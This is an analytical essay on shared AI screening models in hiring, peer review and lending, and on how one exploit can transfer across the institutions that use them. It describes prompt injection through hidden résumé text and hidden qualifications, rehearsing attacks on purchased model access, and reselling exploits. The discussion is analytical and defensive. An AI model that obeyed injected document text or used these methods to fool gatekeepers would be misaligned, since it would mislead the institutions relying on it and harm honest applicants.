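# Shared gatekeeper models and correlated exploitability across institutions

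## Shared screening models and how they can be exploited

A gatekeeper model is an AI model whose output decides, or largely decides, whether an institution accepts a case, rejects it or passes it to a person. The case may be a job application, a scientific paper, a loan request or an insurance claim. Institutions use these models because they receive more cases than their staff can read, and they often buy the models from the same suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

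If a way of writing an application wins an undeserved pass from a shared screening model once, it may work at every institution that uses the model. Applicants have a reason to look for such a trick and are well placed to use it because, as Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield*, an automated résumé screener works on a document the applicant supplies.

Gatekeepers do three jobs. Screening sorts cases into accept and reject, review attaches a score or an assessment for someone else to weigh, and triage sets the order in which people look at cases. The hiring-software company pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained, screened applicants with models that marked each one "recommend" or "do not recommend". The largest trial of AI review so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where an AI system wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. According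 to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), the system gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer, so it was not quite a gatekeeper. Silverchair, the company behind the manuscript-submission system ScholarOne, sells journals a form of triage that gives each paper a "journal fit" score on arrival, meant to let editors reject or redirect it within minutes.

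Triage becomes screening when there are too many applications for anyone to read. Each position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. With fewer applications, a reviewer might still consider someone the model did not recommend. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18–31% of the time.

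### From submission to decision

When a résumé arrives as a PDF, software first extracts its text, which may differ from what a person sees on the page. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares an image of the page with the extracted text and flags anything a human reader could not have seen. Many systems next parse the text into fields such as skills, experience and education, and match those against the job's requirements. A program then combines the applicant's material with the employer's instructions, and the model returns a score.

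A threshold turns the score into a decision. At pymetrics, scores ranged from 0 to 1, and on average 41.8% of applications fell below the threshold of 0.5. Its models scored how applicants played online games rather than documents, but the last steps are the same. Some clients preferred three or five tiers to a plain yes or no. Hiring managers look at applicants only after this step, and mostly at those above the threshold.

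An exploit is an input, or a reusable way of altering inputs, that makes a gatekeeper give the answer the sender wants even though the input lacks the merit the gatekeeper is meant to detect. The best-known kind is prompt injection, in which text placed in a document makes a model that reads it follow the author's wishes instead of the institution's. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness to software combining untrusted input with a more trusted party's prompt. Zhang and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include hidden qualifications that contain no command. They suspect these are more reliable, because parsing tends to discard a stray command but keep a list of skills. If they are right, an exploit's success depends as much on the software around the model as on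 the model itself.

An injection may have no effect, so Barach compares each altered résumé with the unaltered version. An attack succeeds if the model follows the injected instruction, if the score rises by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale, or if the verdict moves up to the most favorable class. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

### Degrees of sharing

A monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same model or closely related ones, as opposed to a polyculture, in which they rely on different models. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied the term to firms that all use the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended it to systems built in similar ways. The wider sense is more useful here because institutions can share a model to different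 degrees.

The simplest case is several institutions using the same vendor's model. Among the pymetrics models, 42 screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company would also be rejected by any other using the same model. Clients of one vendor do not always share a model, however. pymetrics trained a classifier for each client on the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role. Yet 12 of its games were common to all positions, and it reused an applicant's results for 330 days. An applicant who had found a successful way to play would have carried the same results to the next employer, where a different classifier scored them.

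Different vendors may also build on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that each adapts to its own product. Products that look different can therefore share most of their machinery, though how much they share depends on how each vendor adapts the model. In experiments with image and language models, Bommasani and colleagues found in 2022 that systems failed the same people more often when developers trained only a simple final layer on top of an unchanged foundation model than when they retrained the model itself. Their overall results were mixed, and sharing a foundation model did not always make failures coincide. The pattern is clearer for large language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide substantially more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. They also coincide more between models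 that are individually accurate, which makes it harder to assemble a polyculture from good models.

A third tie, distillation, is harder to see from outside. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, and two models with different owners and architectures may have learned from the same teacher. The teacher's outputs then act as shared training data. In the 2022 experiments, the same people reliably failed everywhere only when the models shared training data, so there is some reason to expect models distilled from the same teacher to inherit common errors, though this doesn't establish whether they also inherit common exploits.

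### Correlated error and correlated exploitability

Models can make the same mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. On a benchmark of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This is correlated error, in which different decision-makers make the same mistake on the same honest case more often than chance predicts. Correlated exploitability is the tendency of one exploit to work on many decision-makers.

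Suppose two institutions each wrongly pass 10% of the bad documents they receive, and every bad document goes to both.

| A bad document passes | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| both institutions | 1% | 10% |
| exactly one | 18% | 0% |
| neither | 81% | 90% |

Each institution's own error rate is 10% in both columns, so neither would notice a difference by auditing itself. Sharing a model changes how often both institutions err on the same document. If their models are related but not identical, the chance that a document passes both falls between the two columns. It equals *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each institution's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a 10% error rate, a correlation of one half gives 5.5%.

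Sharing a model has an advantage here, because a bad document gets past at least one institution only 10% of the time, compared with 19% when the models are independent. A sender who needs only one acceptance and submits the same document everywhere without adapting it would therefore rather face many different models.

But senders can also test and revise. Suppose a sender has found a document that passes the first institution's screening. It still has only a 10% chance of passing at a second institution with an independent model, but it is certain to pass at one with a shared model that treats the same input the same way. The 10% error rate describes documents as they happen to arrive, whereas this sender has deliberately chosen one that the model gets wrong and can build the next one the same way. Transfer is when an exploit found on one model succeeds on another. Vassilev and colleagues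 describe it as a standard route for attackers who cannot inspect their target and so develop the exploit on a substitute model.

Correlated error and correlated exploitability can occur separately. Two employers may run the same model and misjudge the same honest applicants, yet differ in their exposure to an exploit because they prepare documents differently. Barach put injected résumés through an unprotected pipeline and a protected one, and the injections succeeded every time in the first and never in the second. The test used 104 synthetic documents and a program that simulated a screening model, so its rates can't be applied to commercial products, but it illustrates how the same model can be exploitable in one pipeline and protected in another. Conversely, two models that disagree about many borderline applicants might share a weakness that ordinary applications never trigger. Figures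 on how often institutions agree about honest cases are therefore only indirect evidence about exploits.

### How sharing can lower quality without an attacker

The formal study of algorithmic monoculture began with Kleinberg and Raghavan, who asked whether institutions can make worse decisions collectively by all adopting the same better tool, even when nothing unusual happens and nobody cheats.

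One model of shared screening has two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. The firms cannot see each candidate's true value, so each ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluators or a vendor's more accurate algorithm. If both firms use human evaluators, their rankings are independent, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, including the same errors. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

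The result depends on two conditions. The first, which Kleinberg and Raghavan call "preference for the first position", is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm hiring second therefore does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's equally accurate one, because the copy leaves it with the second candidate. The other condition, "preference for weaker competition", is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then left over.

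By the theorem, if both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will want to use whatever the other does. Yet the total value of the people hired would be higher if both firms had kept their human evaluators.

The proof starts with an algorithm only as accurate as the human evaluators. If a firm's rival uses this algorithm, the first condition implies that the firm prefers its own evaluators. Suppose the algorithm then improves until the firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, two firms sharing the algorithm each earn what a firm with human evaluators earns against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, this is less than the firm would earn if its rival also had human evaluators, so both firms are worse off than under two independent human rankings. If the algorithm improves very slightly more, adopting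 it becomes strictly better, but most of the loss remains. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox in traffic, where a new road can slow everyone down once each driver takes it.

The loss can be small. With three candidates, values spread evenly around zero and bell-curve noise in the rankings, welfare falls by about 4% in some settings. In an example with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected payoff drops only from about 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also doesn't always appear. The theorem's conditions hold for any set of candidates under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking, but sharing makes no difference under another, Plackett–Luce. A sufficiently accurate algorithm also removes the problem, because both firms then hire from the true top of the list. The theorem shows that an algorithm can be more accurate for each firm without being better for all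 of them together, but it doesn't establish how often sharing lowers welfare in real markets.

The theorem needs no attacker. The candidates in this model do nothing whatever to influence their rank, and all the errors are random noise.

### Outcome homogenization

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the loss to the firms. Bommasani and colleagues turned in 2022 to the people on the other side of the decision, and defined outcome homogenization as the extent to which particular individuals or groups receive negative outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure for individuals is a ratio:

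*H* = (share of people who fail at every institution) ÷ (product of the institutions' separate failure rates)

If the institutions' decisions are independent, *H* is 1. If two institutions each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and both reject the same ones, *H* is 10% divided by the 1% expected by chance, or 10. Dividing by the expected rate reveals this overlap even when the overall error rate is low, since two very accurate models may wrongly reject the same few people. Data from real hiring later showed that such rejections by every institution were more common than chance predicts.

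Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that this is a harm of monoculture. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. With three candidates, two firms with one job each, and every possible ranking equally likely, a given candidate misses out in 2 of 6 cases under a shared ranking and 12 of 36 under separate rankings, which is one third either way. The argument is sound when the number of places is fixed. It has less force for an insurer that can pay every claim above a threshold, because the number of people turned away is not fixed in advance.

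Hedden and Raghavan's survey also shows which problems the literature has focused on. They treat exclusion as the most prominent objection to monoculture, but find the loss of information from relying on a single judgment more compelling. Gaming appears as half of an objection about agency, that a single algorithm may make it too hard for people to earn a better outcome and too easy to get one without earning it. They conclude that considerations of agency count both for and against monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan had opened their paper with the familiar comparison to a crop that a single pathogen can destroy, but set it aside to show that monoculture can do damage in ordinary conditions. The measures that came out of this work, total hiring quality and *H*, therefore describe what happens to applicants who do not try to game the model.

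## The case that a shared gatekeeper attracts attackers

Finding an exploit takes time and money, and some people will spend both if they expect a return. The best argument against sharing a gatekeeper treats the search as an investment. Someone who looks for an exploit pays the discovery cost, *F*, once. Each use then costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, and a success is worth *v*. If the exploit can reach *n* decisions, it pays when

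*n*(*qv* − *c*) > *F*

Suppose that finding an exploit costs $50,000, each use of it costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, and a success is worth $200. Each use then earns $50 on average, so the attacker breaks even at 1,000 decisions. Attacking a model that handles 600 decisions would bring in only $30,000, so it is not worth doing. If the model handles 6,000, the attack would bring in $300,000, for a profit of $250,000.

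The larger model is no easier to fool than the smaller one. Suppose ten institutions each put 600 applications through their own unrelated model. An attacker who reasons this way would attack none of them. If all ten switched to one equally good model, they would become a target worth $250,000. An institution choosing a vendor has little reason to consider the added risk, since most of it falls on the vendor's other customers.

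With these invented figures, sharing changes the attacker's decision only if finding a trick costs between $30,000 and $300,000. Below that range, the attacker would go after even the ten separate models, and above it, the attacker would leave even the shared one alone. The argument is therefore weakest for tricks that cost almost nothing to find.

An attacker can treat the ten models as one target even if they aren't identical. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) defines systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) as the number of distinct exploits needed to break a chosen share of a set of models, divided by the number of models. If each of the ten models needs its own exploit, SAR for the whole set is 1, and breaking them all costs $500,000 for a return of $300,000. If one exploit breaks all ten, SAR is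 0.1 and the discovery cost is back to $50,000.

Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, reach a similar result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) for AI agents that act for financial institutions. They find that the risk that diversification cannot remove grows with the number of agents sharing a model if the attacker's prize grows in proportion to that number and the cost of the attack stays the same. The inequality above relies on the same two conditions. Their parameters are illustrative, so the paper clarifies what the argument needs but does not establish that real attackers face such costs and prizes.

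The first condition is doubtful in hiring. If an employer interviews a fixed number of people, an exploit is worth less to each applicant as more applicants use it, and *v* falls as *n* rises. If an insurer pays every claim above a threshold, the exploit keeps its value as more claimants use it, at least until the insurer notices its losses.

### Rehearsal, resale and unfamiliar targets

Besides raising *n*, sharing can make each attempt more profitable. If a vendor sells its model to anyone, an attacker can buy access and test documents in private. In the example, a sender who submits only documents that pass these tests would pay the $10 only for successes. Ignoring the cost of the tests, this would raise the average return per decision from $50 to $57.

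Rehearsal matters more when failure is expensive. Suppose each submission cost the sender $70, perhaps because it put a reputation at risk. Blind attempts would then lose $10 each on average, so the exploit would be unprofitable no matter how many decisions it targeted. With rehearsal, it would earn $39 per decision. However, the rehearsal has to resemble the institution's actual screening, and Barach's results suggest that it may not if each institution prepares documents differently before passing them to the model.

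A single applicant might send a few dozen applications, far short of the 1,000 decisions needed to break even, so whoever invests the $50,000 is more likely to sell the exploit or a service that uses it. Buyers and imitators don't pay for discovery, so the exploit is worthwhile for them whenever *qv* exceeds *c* plus any price they pay for it. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models loan applicants who can fake their information at low cost or truly improve at high cost, and who move toward whichever strategy is doing better. A successful trick can spread through such a population without every applicant having to work out how the lender's algorithm behaves. But customers can also pass the trick on, which makes it harder for the discoverer to earn back the $50,000.

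Criminals who attack personal computers already trade in this way. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reported that attackers could buy Windows malware on the black market for hundreds or thousands of dollars, while those targeting Macs mostly had to build their own tools, which kept the number of attacks low. But in 2011 researchers found a kit on sale that, according to TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011), let people without technical skills make password-stealing web pages aimed at Mac browsers.

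An attacker with an exploit for a shared model can also use it on institutions they know almost nothing about. They need to know only that a company uses the model, or they can send a document containing the exploit to many companies and expect a good number of them to use the model. Computer security specialists noticed this advantage long before institutions began screening documents with AI.

### The precedent in software security

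Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had made a large share of the world's computers vulnerable to the same attacks at the same time. Windows then accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. According to the paper, the worms Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

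Geer and colleagues base their main argument on the difference between redundancy and diversity. A spare computer protects against a random fault because the two machines are unlikely to fail together. But if both have the same flaw, an attack that can reach both can exploit it in both, so only a different kind of machine helps. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

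Some of this applies to gatekeepers. A second screening by the same model adds little protection against a document designed to fool it. But a worm copies itself from one machine to the next, while someone has to submit each manipulated résumé or claim, so each use takes effort and the damage grows more slowly. Besides market share, Geer and colleagues blamed what they saw as the unusual complexity of Windows and users' slowness to install patches. When Slammer struck, a patch for the flaw had been available for six months. The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

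*CyberInsecurity* explains how far one attack can spread, but has less to say about why an attacker would choose one platform over another. Adam O'Donnell, then at the security company Cloudmark, took up that question in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (2008), which asks why there was so little malware for Macs. A *Forbes* article by Andy Greenberg, carried by MacSurfer, sets out the model. O'Donnell assumed that everyone without a Mac ran antivirus software, that it caught 80% of new malware, that Mac users ran none, and that all computers were equally valuable to infect. If *f* is the share of computers that are not Macs, the two targets are equally attractive when

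(1 − 0.8)*f* = 1 − *f*

The solution is *f* = 5/6, so attackers should turn to Macs once Macs exceed one sixth of the market (about 16.7%). In general, if antivirus software catches a fraction *d* of malware, the threshold is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). Better defenses on the dominant platform therefore lower the market share at which attackers turn to the other platform.

| Share of malware caught on non-Mac computers | Mac share at which attackers turn to Macs |
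|---|---|
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

(O'Donnell told a reporter, in an interview carried by Computerwoche, that a 90% detection rate would bring the threshold to about 6%, but the formula gives 9.1%.)

When attackers choose a target, a large lead in market share can outweigh almost any lead in security. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) recounts O'Donnell's example, in which Windows has 85% of the market and Macs have 4%. If Macs stop 80% of attacks, Windows has to stop more than 99% before attackers have any reason to target Macs instead.

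O'Donnell's model is simpler than the investment inequality because it has no discovery cost and no cost per use. It therefore compares the returns from two targets but does not determine whether either is worth attacking. He acknowledged to Greenberg that it also omits the cost of learning to attack a new platform.

### How the prediction fared

The attacks came sooner than the 2008 threshold implied. In April 2012, malware called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs. *Musings* (2012), in ;login:, estimated that Macs made up about 11% of computers at the time. O'Donnell attributed the early attacks to antivirus software having improved more than he expected. Greenberg put the lowest detection rate in a recent test, 93%, into the equation and got a threshold of 6.5%.

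That revision isn't very convincing. Apple had passed 6.5% years earlier, so the new figure puts the attacks too early, whereas the original put them too late. The two detection rates also may not measure the same thing, since O'Donnell's 80% referred to new variants of malware and the test used a set of 300,000 samples. Macs' exact share was uncertain too. TUAW cites a sales-based estimate of 9.7% at the end of 2010 and an estimate of 11.7–17.6% a few months later, based on visits to popular websites in the United States, Canada and several European countries. With estimates this far apart, it is hard to test a threshold stated to the nearest percentage point.

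The prediction did better on direction, since attacks on Macs increased as their market share grew. Securelist, a security blog, points out that researchers published many exploitable flaws in Mac software in 2007, but criminals showed little interest until around 2011, when Macs passed 5% of the worldwide market. If exploits were available all along, low market share is a plausible explanation for the delay. Fortune (2015) reported a security firm's finding that Macs had faced more malware that year than in the previous five years combined, as Apple's sales rose and its rivals' fell.

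There are other explanations for these attacks. Flashback used a flaw in Java that Apple left unpatched for 48 days after Oracle released a fix, so Apple's slowness may have mattered as much as its market share. Windows users were also still the main target in 2012, whereas a strict reading of the model would suggest that attackers would abandon Windows for Macs. The history supports the loose claim that attackers pay more attention to a platform as it grows, but it doesn't show a sharp threshold that anyone could calculate in advance.

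Later models let more of the parties respond to one another. In Arce's 2016 model, users choose a platform by weighing the benefits of a large network against the risk of attack. In equilibrium, the ratio of one platform's market share to its rival's equals the square root of the rival's vulnerability divided by its own. A platform with nine times as many users as its rival would have to be 81 times less vulnerable. Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, also lets the platforms choose their defenses, and finds that attackers target a platform more as its market share grows, regardless of those defenses. Under some conditions, stronger security encourages attacks because it attracts more users, which makes the platform a larger target.

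The square-root rule probably doesn't apply to gatekeepers, because the users Arce describes benefit from one another's presence, as people do on a social network, while an employer gains little when other employers buy the same screening model. The effect of stronger security applies more readily to gatekeepers. A vendor known for resisting manipulation may win customers, and each new customer increases the number of decisions that a successful exploit could reach.

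### Gaming one score or improving them all

A shared gatekeeper may also affect people who would never think of themselves as attackers. An ordinary applicant has limited time and can spend it on becoming better qualified or just on looking that way. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied this choice in a paper published in 2020 and first circulated as *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). In their model, a person divides effort among several activities, and this effort produces features such as test scores. The evaluator sees and rewards only the features, not the effort. The person has no reason to prefer the activities the evaluator wants to encourage, apart from the reward.

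Gaming tends to raise one score a lot, while real improvement raises every score by a smaller amount. Suppose that an hour of gaming adds 3 points to one score and an hour of study adds 1 point to each. An applicant judged on a single score gains three times as much by gaming as by studying. If five scores count equally, an hour of gaming still adds only 3 points in total, while an hour of study adds 5.

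Hedden and Raghavan use this model to explain why a monoculture might encourage gaming, which works best when there is only one evaluation to aim at. However, the original model has one evaluator who looks at several features. Replacing those features with separate institutions requires assuming that the applicant cares about the total of all the scores. Someone who needs only one job might do better to pick one firm and game its model, which is why Hedden and Raghavan reply that a polyculture can reward gaming too.

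The comparison also assumes that gaming one score leaves the others unchanged. If five different models read the same résumé and the same false claim raises all five scores, an hour of gaming adds 15 points and an hour of study still adds 5. Replacing one model with five then does not discourage the false claim. The institutions would need different evidence, such as a work sample or a reference.

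Kleinberg and Raghavan's own result also supports this. If a person can get better features by moving effort from the intended activity into gaming, no decision rule based on those features can reward the intended effort. An employer can't solve the problem by reweighting the same features, because whichever ones it rewards, people can improve them with less effort by gaming. This applies to a small employer with its own model as much as to a vendor with thousands of clients.

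Applicants in the 2020 model also understand how the decision rule works and always try to raise their scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes both assumptions. Its applicants want only a reasonably high chance of passing, and they may not know the rule, for example because it is proprietary. A widely sold model is easier to learn about than one that a single institution keeps to itself. If applicants can practice on it and compare results, they come closer to knowing as much as the 2020 model assumes.

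### What would count against this view

If sharing attracts attackers, then among gatekeepers with similar defenses, those that make more decisions should receive more attack effort per decision. The proportion of submissions that contain an exploit would be a better test of this than the number of attacks, because a model that makes ten times as many decisions would receive ten times as many manipulated documents even if people submitted them regardless of which model would read them. The price of an exploit for a popular model compared with one for an obscure model would also be informative. Field studies that find manipulated résumés or papers show that people try to exploit gatekeepers, but they support the claim that sharing attracts attackers only if manipulation is more common where more institutions share a model.

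The proportion of applicants who try to manipulate a model might not rise with its share of decisions. An applicant who really wants to work at one company has a reason to game that company's model even if nobody else uses it. People may also choose whatever trick is easiest, or copy one they have read about without knowing which model it was meant for. If most manipulation is like this, concentrating decisions in one model would still let a successful trick spread further, but it would not lead more people to look for one.

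The view would also fail if discovery costs rose as fast as the number of decisions. In the example, a vendor that handles 6,000 decisions could remove the attacker's profit by raising the discovery cost from $50,000 to $300,000, reducing the success rate from 30% to about 9%, or blocking the exploit before it had been used on 1,000 decisions. If the success rate fell below 5%, the average use would earn less than its $10 cost, so the exploit would lose money however many institutions shared the model.

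## The case for one well-defended gatekeeper

Sharing a model helps an attacker who plans to reuse an exploit thousands of times, but it hinders someone with one bad application who needs only one acceptance, because each separate model would give them another chance to get through. The case for a shared gatekeeper rests partly on stopping this second kind of applicant, and partly on the claim that many institutions can defend one model together better than each can defend its own.

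### Shopping around

Suppose ten institutions each run an independent model that wrongly passes 10% of bad documents. A sender who submits one bad document to all ten has a chance of about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one acceptance. With *n* independent models and an error rate of *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all ten institutions share one model with the same 10% error rate, the chance is 10%.

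| Institutions tried | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

To hold this sender to a 10% chance, the ten independent models would each need an error rate of about 1%.

Ten separate models produce an average of one wrong acceptance per sender, and a shared model produces the same average by wrongly accepting one sender in ten at all ten institutions. If 100 unqualified people apply to ten firms and everyone who passes gets an offer, both arrangements lead to 100 mistaken offers on average. But a person can usually take only one job, so separate models put about 65 unqualified people into jobs, while a shared model puts in about 10.

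That comparison treats the pass mark as fixed. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, instead fix the number of jobs. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error, which is the same at every firm under monoculture and separate for each firm under polyculture. An applicant gets a job if their highest score clears the pass mark, so extra applications improve their chances under polyculture but make no difference under monoculture, where all their scores are the same. Since polyculture gives everyone more chances at a high score, its pass mark has to be higher to fill the same number of jobs.

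The higher cutoff weakens the shopping-around argument. Strong applicants get extra chances too, and Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, firms using different models (a polyculture) end up hiring only the best applicants, provided that very large errors are rare enough. In follow-up work, they found that when large errors are common, firms in a polyculture can end up choosing at random. They did not model attackers, but an exploit is probably more like a very large error than an ordinary one, since it can lift a score past any realistic cutoff. A sender whose trick works on one model in ten would still gain by trying many firms.

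### Second attempts

Now suppose the sender revises the document after each rejection instead of submitting the same one everywhere, and that each new version has a fresh 10% chance. The chance of at least one acceptance is then 65% even if the ten firms share a model, because applying to ten firms gives the sender ten attempts on that model. Once a version passes the shared model, every remaining firm accepts it too. The sender therefore gets 4.1 acceptances on average, compared with one against separate models, so sharing is now a serious weakness rather than an advantage.

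A shared vendor can keep a sender from retrying at each institution by linking the attempts. Pymetrics reused applicants' results, so someone who failed at one client could not simply try a different approach at another that used the same games. Ten institutions with separate models would have to exchange records to link attempts this way.

This protection also burdens honest applicants. Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that a strict monoculture, in which one firm's scores go straight to the next, leaves people unable to learn from a rejection and do better elsewhere. They reply that a sensible shared algorithm would respond to real changes, such as further education, and that the freedom to keep trying tends to favor people with time and money. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common Application, a shared form for US colleges, showing that students who applied to 15 or more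 colleges were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

This is a reasonable answer on fairness, but it makes the security problem harder. The more readily a vendor rescores revised applications, the more attempts it gives someone searching for an exploit. Limiting attempts also does little to stop an attacker who can test them in private.

### Combining several models into one

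Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate models can reward gaming too, and they argue that a shared system can discourage gaming if it combines several models.

Suppose, as before, that an hour of gaming adds 3 points to one model's score and an hour of study adds 1 point to every model's score. An applicant is 2 points below the cutoff at each of five firms. If the firms use separate models, an hour of gaming gets the applicant past one cutoff, while an hour of study isn't enough to pass any. If the firms share one ordinary model, gaming is even more attractive, because the same hour gets the applicant past all five.

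If all five firms instead use an ensemble that averages the five models' scores, an hour of gaming adds only 0.6 points, while an hour of study still adds 1. The applicant can reach the cutoff with two hours of study or about three hours and twenty minutes of gaming, so study is now the better choice. Targeting a particular firm no longer helps, because all five use the same ensemble.

The advantage disappears if the same trick works on enough of the component models. In an ensemble of ten models, a trick that works on three adds 0.9 points to the average, slightly less than an hour of study adds, and a trick that works on four adds 1.2. The ensemble discourages gaming only if most exploits fail to transfer between its components.

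How the ensemble combines the scores also matters. In their discussion of accuracy, Hedden and Raghavan mention an ensemble that gives each candidate the highest score from any model, which in Peng and Garg's setting becomes as accurate as polyculture. This would be a poor choice for security because a sender would need to fool only one component, which recreates the shopping-around problem inside a single system. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, averaging the scores led to better hires than using separate models, which in turn did better than one ordinary shared model. However, all the errors in those simulations were random, and the candidates did not try to influence them.

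Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that such an ensemble is practical. One firm may give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media, and a central designer may not find it worthwhile to collect both kinds of data. A vendor could run several models on the same résumé for less money, but then one false claim might raise every score.

### Attacks that diversity stops and attacks it helps

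Computer security specialists had a similar debate about whether an organization should run the same software on every machine. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, later criticized the case against monoculture in a 2010 blog post, *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He argued that one operating system "locked down by experts" is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. He also noted that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so adding a different system can give attackers another way in.

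Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, call a monoculture combined with automated diversity "a very sensible defense". They had set out their reasoning after a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Their workshop report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three classes:

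- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes by the people who install and set up software. A monoculture helps, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and everyone can use it.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because every machine has the same flaw, and diversity can help.
- Trust attacks exploit the fact that machines in a group trust one another. Diversity makes these easier, because different machines have different flaws and the attacker needs to break into only one.

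Shared gatekeepers can fail in similar ways. The unprotected pipeline in Barach's test resembles a configuration problem, which one expert vendor might well fix more reliably than a hundred personnel departments. Exploiting a flaw in the model itself corresponds to a technology attack. The equivalent of a trust attack is possible when one institution treats another's acceptance as evidence of merit, as an employer does with a previous job or a funding body does with a published paper. A sender who gets past the weakest gatekeeper can then get past the others more easily.

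The automated diversity that Birman and Schneider recommend carries over less well to gatekeepers. It randomly changes details such as where a program stores its data in memory, so that an attack written for one copy usually crashes another instead of taking control of it. The program still does the same job, so a gatekeeper rewritten this way would give every document the same score as before, including documents designed to fool it. Automated diversity has a similar limit in software, according to the workshop report, because it cannot stop attacks that misuse what an interface was designed to do. To stop an exploit from transferring, copies of a gatekeeper would have to judge some documents differently, and the institutions would lose some of the consistency they gained by sharing it.

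Their advice to the Air Force also depended on their belief that configuration errors were the main source of vulnerability, which they could not check because the workshop had no data on how common each class of attack was. Even in this favorable account of monoculture, they expected attackers to move to technology and trust attacks once a standard configuration had closed off the easier attacks.

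A column in Communications of the ACM also questions the benefits of diversity. Two pumps from different manufacturers make a plant more reliable only if either pump can do the whole job, one can fail without affecting the other, their designs differ deeply, and they work well together. Ten institutions with separate gatekeepers don't meet the first condition, because each institution has only one model guarding its decisions. Suppose each model wrongly passes a bad document 10% of the time, and the models' errors are independent. If one institution ran all ten models and required every one to approve, the document would have a one in 10 billion chance of passing. If ten institutions each ran one of the models, a sender who tried them all would have a 65% chance of getting the document past at least one.

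### When failures arrive together

An exploit can affect the verdicts of everyone who learns of it, while a mistaken verdict on one document affects only its sender. Suppose ten lenders use AI models to approve loans. Each year there is a 10% chance that someone finds an exploit for a given model, and any lender using that model then makes so many bad loans that it fails. The arithmetic is the same as for shopping around, but applied to lender failures.

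| Lender failures in a year | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 65% | 10% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.16% | 10% |
| Chance of all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

If every failure costs $10 million regardless of what happens to the other lenders, the expected loss is $10 million a year under both arrangements. Sharing leads to more years with little or no loss and a few with very large losses. Individual bad loans fit this assumption, because one lender's loss doesn't make another lender's bad loan more expensive.

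Failures can also make one another worse. *Systemic risk prevention policies targeting systemically important banks* (2023) describes systemic risk as the collapse of a whole system or market, which can happen when institutions depend on one another and failures cascade. *Covid-19* (2020), an article on insuring against pandemics, explains that financial links between firms can turn one default into several and add bankruptcy costs. If one failure costs $10 million and the total cost grows with the square of the number of failures, ten failures cost $1 billion. The expected loss is then $19 million a year with separate models and $100 million with a shared one.

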